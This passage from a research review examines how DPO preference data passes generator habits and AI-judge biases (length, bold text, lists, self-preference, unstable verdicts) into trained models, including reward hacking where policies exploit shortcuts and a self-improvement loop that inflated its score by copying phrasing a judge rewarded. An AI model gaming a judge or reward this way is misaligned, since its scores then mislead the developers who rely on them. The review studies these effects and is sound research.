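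The formula covers only single features, not combinations. In the example with opposite rates, a policy could still learn to favour bullets in text that resembles the first pair of generators' output and avoid them in text that resembles the second pair's. That is presumably harder to learn than a general preference for bullets, but a zero average gap does not rule it out.

### One pair against a judged pool

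Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many generators had written the responses in that data, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts, replaced every response with one from a fixed pair of generators, and labelled the larger generator's response as chosen. They then ran DPO on six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, and tested the models on seven benchmarks.

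All six models improved with the judged data, by an average of 2.2 points. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, three models improved and three got worse, for an average loss of 0.4 points. Qwen1.5-7B had the largest drop, gaining 1.1 points with the judged data but losing 3.0 with data from the Qwen3 pair.

To check that the Qwen3 pair was not a bad choice, they tried four more pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families on four of the models. The average result over the five pairs was below the judged data's on all four models, although a single pair sometimes matched or beat it. For example, Mistral-7B gained 0.80 points from the Gemma 2 pair and 0.52 from the judged data. They also trained OLMo 2 1B itself, in case the prompts suited only the model they were collected for. It gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost an average of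 0.1 from the single pairs.

Reward accuracy, by contrast, was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the judged data, averaged over models, pairs and learning rates. The margins were also larger. This is reward hacking as Curci and colleagues define it. They argue that the extra accuracy must come from something other than quality, because the prompts and the difference in quality were the same in both settings.

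The second half of that premise is doubtful. The responses were new, and the quality gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B may not match the gap between two responses that a judge picked from a pool. A judge also makes mistakes, and inconsistent labels lower reward accuracy. Cleaner labels could therefore account for part of the 27%, but they would not explain why the benchmark scores didn't rise.

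Length is the most obvious cue in the single-pair data. In the judged data, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. For both Qwen3 model pairs, it was longer in about 82% of cases, with a median difference of more than 500 characters. For the Gemma 2 pair, the figures were 87% and 723 characters. The two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias (48% and 44%, with medians close to zero), but their data did not reliably train better models. It gave Qwen2-1.5B the largest gains of the five pairs but made OLMo 2 1B slightly worse, while the Qwen3 data made OLMo 2 1B slightly better.

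Curci and colleagues therefore looked for subtler habits. They recorded 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The features included bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer, but not length. They then used a logistic regression on these features to tell chosen from rejected responses, and measured its success by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100% for another pair, which formatting alone separated perfectly.

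One could object that an answer marker may be part of the task. Curci and colleagues reply that a required marker would appear in both responses and so could not separate them. But a larger model may follow formatting instructions more often than a smaller one, and then the marker would reflect a real difference in quality. Curci and colleagues also report no matching AUROC for the judged data, so it is unclear how much of this separability is specific to single pairs.

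Their last experiment changed the number of generators without adding a judge. They ranked nine models by their scores on three benchmarks and sorted them into high, middle and low tiers. For each prompt they drew two tiers at random, then one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in points.

| Trained model | Judged pool | Average single pair | Nine generators, no judge |
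|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with the average single pair, but none did as well as with the judged data. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the four models gained between 2.3 and 9.1 points. Results on other tests were mixed. Qwen1.5-4B, which gained the most on IFEval, lost 3.1 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on a coding test.

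The formula suggests why the benefit was modest. High-tier models always won and low-tier models always lost, so only middle-tier models appeared on both sides. If the tiers use bullets at average rates h, m and l, the three pairings have gaps of h − m, h − l and m − l. When each pairing is equally likely, m cancels out and the average gap is two-thirds of h − l. Mixing models within each tier averages out their individual quirks, but a habit that strong models share would still predict the label quite well.

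A second reason to be careful about these gains is that IFEval was one of the three benchmarks used to sort the generators into tiers, so the chosen responses came from models that are good at following instructions. Training on those responses could have taught the skill even without diversity.

### The case for fixed pairs

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a gap in quality within each pair is enough to teach a policy. They started with Tülu 3 8B, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO. Its standard preference data come from much larger generators and a GPT-4o judge, and the judging alone costs about $10,000. They replaced these data with pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4,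 compared with 63.0 for the standard data. The Qwen pairs also matched the judged data on OLMo 2 7B, with a score of 55.0 against 54.8.

These results contradict those of Curci and colleagues fairly directly, and no experiment has established why. The two groups used different generators and students. Geng and colleagues trained models fresh from fine-tuning, whereas the later study mostly used finished chat models. But single pairs also failed with OLMo 2 1B, which was fresh from fine-tuning. Model size does not explain the difference either, since two of the models that did poorly with single pairs have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

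The content of the pairs may matter more. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). They suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, and in their Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen response was usually much longer. A policy trained on Geng and colleagues' data may therefore have learned to avoid rambling, and one trained on Curci and colleagues' data may have learned to write more.

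Geng and colleagues also ran the clearest demonstration so far that DPO can push a style feature far beyond its level in the training data, although they meant it as support for delta learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reduced this to 4.4, as expected when a model imitates responses with three. DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels, the count fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1.

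The experiment used headings as a proxy for quality and showed that a model can go beyond both examples in a pair. If headings are a shortcut, the same result is a warning, because DPO extrapolates along any consistent difference between the two responses, whether or not it is useful.

They make a similar point in theory by analysing a logistic regression that learns to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse one's. The difference between the teachers has a useful part, which points towards the truth, and a spurious part. The student improves if the useful part outweighs any overlap between the spurious part and the student's own errors. In high dimensions, random errors rarely overlap much, so most pairs of teachers help, provided that training stops before the student fits the spurious part too closely. Curci and colleagues object that generator habits are systematic and appear in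 every pair, which makes it harder to treat them as noise that a useful signal will outweigh.

Training a model to prefer a larger model's responses can make it worse. Geng and colleagues found that pairing a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with its 32- or 14-billion sibling made Tülu worse, although the larger model was better. Their best pair, Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B, lowered Tülu's average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7, while refusals of plain harmful requests hardly changed. The standard judged data also lowered the jailbreak score, to 79.1. Although the size label was right for mathematics, Geng and colleagues suggest that their pair did worse on jailbreaks because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B.

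### How much does correctness teach?

If pairs mainly taught models to prefer right answers, shortcuts would matter less in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta*, using a single generator, Nemotron 4B, to rule out differences between generators. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of right or wrong chosen and rejected responses, and trained Nemotron 8B on each.

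Training on each of the four datasets raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% for the base model to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The gain was largest when the preferred answers were right and the rejected ones wrong, but the score rose even when these were reversed.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. In a separate experiment, a language model rated the reasoning in pairs of responses from two generators of different strength. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rated gap did about as well as training on all 16,500, and the best criterion for choosing pairs was how logically each step followed from the last. A larger gap in ability between the generators also improved results on science and code, but mathematics scores barely changed.

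The reversed pairs are hard to fit into this explanation. Right answers usually come with better reasoning, so training the policy to prefer wrong answers should have taught it worse reasoning and lowered its score. Part of the gain may come from DPO on mathematical text in general, whatever the labels. A run with random labels would have tested that. So a rise in mathematics scores does not prove that the policy learned the difference its developers intended rather than a shortcut.

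For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined strong-against-weak pairs with judged ones because the two kinds improved different skills. They also added weak models to the judged pool to make the rejected responses worse. Judging did not remove length differences. In a fifth of the pairs of each kind, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens in the judged data and 564 in the strong-against-weak data.

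In their slides on the project, *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) list some side effects. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, which is a literal trace of the generator. They also did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to length bias.

### Safety training with the policy's own answers

Safety experiments led Wang and colleagues to a different recommendation. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, varying the sources of the responses and labels. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate is the share of replies that scored 5. The table shows its average and range over the six models.

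| Chosen and rejected responses | Who sets the label | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response over the policy's own | Fixed rule | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open models over the policy's own | Fixed rule | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o over the policy's own | Fixed rule | 54% | 30–66% |
| Pool of six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original dataset | People | 26% | 4–41% |
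| Pool of 11 models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Policy's own responses only | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, and a second safety dataset showed a similar pattern. The methods hardly differed on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, every benchmark average fell between 0.56 and 0.58.

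With self-generated pairs, the training loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly, whereas with GPT-4o's responses it collapsed at once. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. Its scores on the GPT-4o data clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap, but the two groups overlapped a good deal in the self-generated data.

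Across all the models and datasets, safety was best at a moderate level of separability. When the classifier could separate the responses very easily, attack success was high, and Wang and colleagues infer that the policy had learned superficial patterns. When separating them was very hard, safety was also worse, perhaps because the two responses barely differed in safety or the labels contradicted one another. This is plausible, but the points in the plot are not independent experiments, and the three most separable kinds of data all use a fixed label that ignores whether either response is safe.

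They tried to find the superficial pattern by removing one candidate at a time. These tests used the dataset's preferred responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, a setup whose attack success rate was 51% before any removal. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing formatting debris such as stray speaker labels and list symbols, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

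These failed controls are weaker evidence than they seem. If ten habits each have rates of 0.7 and 0.3, removing one lowers the accuracy of a guess based on all ten only from 97% to 96%. A policy that loses one cue can rely more on the others. Wang and colleagues also did not run the controls on the GPT-4o pairs, where the loss had fallen to nearly zero.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second attack success rate, based on whether the reply contains standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the pool of 11 models did best, averaging 36%, and self-generated pairs came second at 54%. This measure is crude, since a model can refuse without using a standard phrase, so GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide. Still, the advantage of self-generated data over a good pool is less certain than the advantage of either over fixed pairs.

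Self-generated pairs can also backfire, as they did in the refusal experiments of Razin, Malladi and colleagues, where most pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues started from models with less safety training and took the best and worst of several responses, which should give more pairs with one clearly safer response. That may be why the results differ, but neither group tested it.

### Many generators or one?

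Curci and colleagues recommend many generators, while Wang and colleagues got their best results from one. These approaches conflict less than they appear to, because both reduce how much knowing the writer tells you about the label. When one model writes both responses, its habits appear at the same rate on both sides before labelling, so the gap in the formula starts at zero. Any gap in the labelled data then comes from the reward model's choices (or, with opposed system prompts, from the instructions). When one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, every difference between them helps predict the label.

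Both groups found that a judged pool beat fixed pairs, the only comparison they both made. Curci and colleagues did not test self-generated pairs, and Wang and colleagues did not test a pool without a reward model. Only Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs clearly reduced general ability. Their largest gaps were on IFEval, which requires the model to write. Wang and colleagues used benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which are mostly multiple choice and may not reflect a change in how a model writes.

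In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) compared all three arrangements. They took responses from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to 60,000 prompts and labelled the same pairs in two ways, once with a reward model and once by always preferring Gemma. They also built pairs from a single generator, labelled by the reward model. Llama 3.2 1B started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval. Training on pairs of its own responses raised this to 22.8%, and training on Gemma–Mistral pairs with the reward model's labels raised it to 20.0%. When Gemma was always preferred, the win rate fell below the starting rate, to 10.3%. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained model began to use more of them too.

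The formula helps explain the difference. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs, so a habit of Gemma's that was unrelated to the verdict would appear on the chosen side 70% of the time and on the rejected side 30%. The difference in how often chosen and rejected responses show the habit would then be only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference between the two models. If Gemma used emojis in 70% of responses and Mistral in 30%, emojis would predict the fixed label with 70% accuracy and the reward model's label with only 58%.

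The fixed rule also changed about 30% of the labels, presumably making many of them wrong, so the damage could come from those wrong labels instead of the emojis. The result also differed on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, where Llama 3.2 1B rose from 10.9% to 14.9% with the fixed label, slightly above the 13.6% it reached with the reward model's labels.

Geng and colleagues made nearly the same comparison and found almost no difference. They had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen 2.5 pairs, and its labels matched the size rule's in 80.5% of them. By the same arithmetic, relabelling should have cut the gap in any unrelated habit to about 60% of its size. The benchmark average was 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. Fixed labels therefore do not always do harm, and the harm seems to depend on which two models generate the responses.

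Mixing pairs of models does not always help either. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately on data from three pairs, each from a different model family. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 or 77.2, depending on the pair. Training on all three datasets together gave 74.9, about the average of the separate runs. This fits the point about roles, since the larger model wrote the preferred response in every pair. The best result, 79.3, came from training on each pair separately and then merging the three sets of weight changes.

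### What the experiments do not show about cause

Curci and colleagues show that fixed pairs leak the label, that reward accuracy rises and that benchmark scores lag, but they do not show that the leak causes the scores to lag. They acknowledge that they never changed the style features directly, which they considered impractical in a large dataset where the relevant features vary by domain. Their nine-generator test changed response quality as well as diversity, and its benefits were uneven.

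Wang and colleagues are further from a causal explanation. All of their fixed-label datasets did badly and all of their reward-model datasets did better, so the labelling may matter more than the generators. They also describe a version of the GPT-4o data in which a reward model picks the winner. Results for that version would help to separate the effect of the labelling from that of the generators, but their table leaves them out. The table also has no row for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

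The bold-heading experiment establishes cause, but only in an artificial dataset where the number of headings was the one difference the researchers controlled. It shows that DPO can greatly amplify a style gap. In ordinary pairs, the responses also differ in quality, and it is still unknown how much of the margin comes from style and how much from quality. To find out, researchers could keep the pairs and labels from a fixed pair of generators but have a third model rewrite both responses in the same style before training. If the benchmark scores then caught up with those from judged data, the generators' styles would probably be the cause of the earlier shortfall.

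## Which biases do AI judges pass on to the trained model?

When a judge picks the winner, the label depends less on which model wrote each response, but the judge's own biases enter the data. These biases are often mild. For example, a judge might choose the longer of two responses in 60% of pairs, and with the usual DPO settings, that can be enough to change the trained model substantially.

### How a slight preference grows

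Suppose the judge chooses the longer response in 60% of 10,000 pairs, and nothing else about the responses predicts the label. Then 6,000 pairs push the policy towards the longer response and 4,000 push it towards the shorter one. As the margin in favour of the longer response grows, the larger group loses weight and the smaller group gains it, until the two balance at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

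With β = 0.1, matching a judge's 60% preference for the longer response requires a gap of 4.1 between the two log-ratios. That gap makes the longer response about 58 times as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it was under the reference model. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, the trained policy would write the longer one 98% of the time. The figure is 69% at β = 0.5, and it matches the judge's 60% only at β = 1.

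During training, the loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.673, so a loss curve would hardly show the change. RLHF would produce the same policy if its reward model learned the same 60% preference, because DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

A slight but consistent preference can also produce a much stronger tilt than 60%. If a judge always gives the longer of two equally good answers 8.1 out of 10 and the shorter 8.0, the longer one wins every time, and the label does not show how close the scores were.

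None of this determines how long the policy's outputs will be, because the loss contains no target length. A policy could fit the labels by lowering the probability of short answers it already rarely wrote, which would barely change its typical output. It could also fit them by lowering the probability of the end-of-response token at every position, which could make its outputs longer than any in the data. The 60% figure indicates the direction in which training pushes length, but the size of the change has to be measured by experiment.

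### Length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and human labels. Chosen responses were only about 5% longer than rejected ones in a dialogue dataset and 8% longer in a summarisation dataset. After DPO, the model's answers were on average twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β gave longer answers.

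Park and colleagues also found that length predicted very little of the implicit reward on the training pairs but explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on unfamiliar text, much as an RLHF policy exploits a reward model. However, part of that correlation is automatic, because the implicit reward of the policy's own text tends to build up token by token even if the policy is not biased towards length. The doubling of output length is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation.

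Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. Carrying that through the DPO derivation gives the loss

−log σ( margin + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) )

where |y| is a response's length in tokens. In the 60% example, suppose that the longer response always has 100 more tokens. With α = 0.004, the extra term is 0.4 when the longer response is the chosen one, which is almost exactly the margin that the labels call for. The policy can then fit the labels without favouring length at all. Pairs in which the shorter response won get more weight, and the rest get less.

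With the penalty, models trained at a low β wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models at a high β, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so this bias probably did not inflate the penalised models' results. In one dialogue run without the penalty, answers nearly doubled in length during the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reported that removing the length bias from the labels before DPO gave higher win rates and better length control than the penalty.

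People labelled the data in those experiments. Geng and colleagues isolated an AI judge's contribution by keeping their Qwen pairs and changing only the labeller, to GPT-4o. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the policy trained on labels from the model-size rule. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers, which is likely, but they did not test this separately.

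DPO itself may favour long answers, whatever the labels. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss is inherently sensitive to length, and its modified version cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long response gives training more terms to adjust. But DPO can also shorten outputs. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), which aimed for a more colloquial style, the judges' agreed choice was the shorter response in 68% of pairs, and DPO made the outputs much too short. Balancing length across the dataset did not help. Outputs still shrank even when the two responses in each pair were within 30 characters of each other, because colloquial phrasing tends to be brief. The direction of the drift therefore came from the judges' preference, and matching lengths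 did not remove that preference because the policy could also learn it through style.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 200 pairs of responses for each of several features. The responses in each pair were identical apart from that feature, so a judge indifferent to it would prefer the version with the feature half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred that version, counting ties as half, and how often Zephyr's implicit reward was higher for it. Zephyr is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

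| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 37.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 58.0% |

Zephyr clearly did not inherit all of GPT-4's biases. A judge can pass on a bias only through pairs where that bias could affect its choice, and bold text, for example, is rare in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues add that GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback's responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, so formatting may have influenced the ratings less than it would have influenced a single overall verdict. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose, since a different version of it may have labelled the data.

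A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very few pairs that vary in format. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added back a small number in which the response with bold text or a list was always preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version. Without any added pairs, the model preferred lists 51% of the time. It preferred them 71.5% of the time when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the preference rose from 57.5% to 61% and 88% at the same two proportions. Nothing in the rest of the data contradicted the added pairs, which may explain why so few were enough.

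They then used these reward models as judges in self-ranking. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. The model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after DPO, whichever reward model had supplied the labels. This happened even with the reward model that had no added pairs, which still preferred bold slightly (57.5%, close to the preference in the length example) after the formatted pairs were deleted.

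### Judges that favour related models

Judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls a judge's preference for its own responses self-preference bias, and examines response style and post-training data as possible causes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge also favours models trained on its output.

*Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-Judge* had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the "student", on each model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score compares two judges. For each judge's own student, it takes the average of the win rates the two judges give that student, then calculates how far the judge's own figure is above that average,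 as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The final score is the average of this percentage over the two judges' students.

The score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini students and 16.4% for the Llama and Gemini students, but close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama students, so the effect is not universal. It was also weaker when the judge was less closely related to the generator. The score was 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series and 2.8% when it was from a different series of the same family.

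The most important result for DPO comes from a smaller experiment, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, sampled two responses to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. DPO on those choices gave a leakage score of 5.2%. Training on the judges' labels alone passed on much less of their preferences than training on their writing did. The score is the average of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on another, from a single pair of student models, so it is only weak evidence of any leakage through labels.

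Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the fine-tuned students' answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had a similar effect. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, although a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. So asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor test of whether it will favour that text.

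When a judge ranks responses from several generators, favouritism towards a related model could also pass that model's habits on to the trained model, because they would appear more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

A developer who evaluates the finished model with the judge that labelled the data may miss all these problems. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. In one run, where a single Qwen3 evaluator selected the data, the trained model did better than the model it started from in 86% of comparisons based on labels from Qwen3 evaluators, but its score from GPT-4o on a chat benchmark fell from 7.41 to 7.18. The comparisons used the probabilities the model gave to responses, so they measured how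 well it had learned the labels, and Yao and colleagues use them only for that.

### Verdicts that change on a second run

A judge's verdict may also depend partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged Judges*, tested nine frontier models on borderline questions, such as whether a response was harmful or a text was AI-generated. When they repeated identical requests at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, between 1.1% (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 11.7% (Grok 4.1 Reasoning) of verdicts changed. Swapping the order of two opposing arguments changed 2–6% of verdicts. The models changed their verdicts far more often when someone argued with them, but a judge that labels preference pairs normally gives one verdict and receives no reply.

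Those were classification tasks, and verdicts can be less stable when a judge chooses between two responses. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge with the same settings changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes and again left the overall score almost unchanged. A judge that ranks models reliably can therefore still give unreliable individual labels. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.71% across judges.

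Random changes dilute a bias too. If 10% of labels flip, a 60% preference for length becomes 58%. The more serious concern is that the changes are concentrated in close calls. In Yorke's experiment, a rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the largest margins. When two answers are about equally good, chance and the judge's biases decide the label. Suppose one answer is clearly better in half of the pairs and length plays no part there, while in the other half the answers are nearly tied and the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. The longer answer then wins 60% of all pairs, and the whole bias comes from the near-ties, which the model learns nothing about quality from.

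An AI judge's labels can be consistent but wrong, and rerunning the judge won't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed only 5.6% of outcomes. But 41.6% of outcomes differed from those the judge gave after reasoning, mostly because it declared more ties when it didn't reason.

### When the policy judges itself

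In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own responses, then used DPO to train it on the resulting pairs. The new model then judged its own responses for the next round. Over three rounds, the model improved at both following instructions and judging.

A bias can also compound over repeated rounds. Each round draws its pairs from the latest policy, so a feature that the last round encouraged is already more common in the new responses. Developers often reset the reference model to the latest policy too, in which case β limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over the whole run. In the length example with β at 0.5, a steady 60% preference for longer answers would raise their share from 50% to 69%, then 84%, then 92% over three rounds. A feature such as bold text can at most appear in every response, but answers can keep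 getting longer. When the policy is also the judge, training may change its preferences as well as its responses, and there is no fixed standard to compare it with.

Experiments with a fixed outside judge show that repeating DPO can itself amplify bias. Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each, using the same biased reward model. After its first round, the model trained in three rounds used bold text and lists about as much as the model trained in one, and by the end it used them much more. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's. The win rate rose quickly, but after adjusting for length it was only 12%.

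Self-judged training shows a similar pattern. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained a model to improve both its answers and its judging. Turning off the method's length control made responses longer and raised the raw win rate, but lowered the length-adjusted win rate. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) labelled new pairs with the policy's own implicit reward and compared this with using a prompted judge. The length-adjusted win rate fell in the third round for both methods. For the prompted judge with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it went from 20.3% to 21.8% and then to 16.9%. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop. Length-adjusted win rate is also an imperfect measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that instructing one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its rate between 23% and 29%.

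Later findings are less uniform. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had models judge individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Over the rounds, 72-billion-parameter models wrote fewer but longer steps, and judging accuracy rose, fell and rose again across the models tested. The paper interprets the longer steps as better reasoning, a claim that is easier to check in mathematics than in chat. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-training, but its reward is the log-probability the model gives to its own response. This reward can miss biases that a model shows when prompted to act as a judge. Outside DPO, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because its outputs copied phrasing that the judge rewarded. None of these studies tracks length, formatting and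 quality together over many self-judged rounds, so it is still unclear how quickly current models drift.

### When users like the same features

A policy that learns to write lists and detailed answers may not have learned a shortcut, because many people like them too. In nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer averaged 192 words and the other 160. Zhang and colleagues found that people also favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. People did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

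Such averages can't show whether people want length or the extra content that often comes with it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a useful criterion to reward models, which is that the reward should not change when a response changes only in attributes that don't cause the real preference, such as length or style. Someone other than the judge still has to decide which attributes those are.

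A study could test whether a judge's preference for a feature, such as lists, is a bias by changing that feature while keeping the content fixed, then showing the same pairs to the judge and to the people who will use the model. If both prefer the list, the preference is real, at least for those users. If only the judge prefers it, a policy that learns to write more lists has learned the judge's bias. Length is the hardest feature to test this way, because adding words without adding content usually makes an answer worse. A fairer test might compare a concise answer with a longer one that adds useful explanation to the same facts.

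The study also needs to vary the prompt and the amount of the feature being tested. People may want a list for assembly instructions but not for a letter of condolence, so a policy that writes lists for both has learned a cruder preference than theirs. Similarly, a preference for 192 words over 160 doesn't show that people want 400.

Even accurate labels can make a policy overuse a feature. If the longer answer wins 60% of human votes, a policy trained with β = 0.1 could write it 98% of the time. That would be reasonable if every user had the same slight preference for longer answers on every prompt. But if 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones, the policy would nearly always disappoint the 40%. The pooled labels are identical in the two cases, so researchers can tell them apart only by recording who voted and on which prompt.

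## What do the training curves reveal, and when do they mislead?

Reward hacking can develop with little change in the training loss. If a judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the policy can learn to strongly favour longer answers while the loss falls by only 0.02. A rapid drop in loss is not necessarily a sign of reward hacking either, because it may only mean that the labels are consistent.

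Loss, reward accuracy, margin and log-probabilities take almost no extra work to log, but they cover only the texts in the dataset. KL divergence, output length and diversity describe what the policy writes, so a team has to sample responses during training to measure them. The experiments on over-optimisation show why the sampling is worthwhile.

### Quality rises, then falls

The 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues are still the natural baseline. The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin passes a threshold. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, which makes 63 combinations. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

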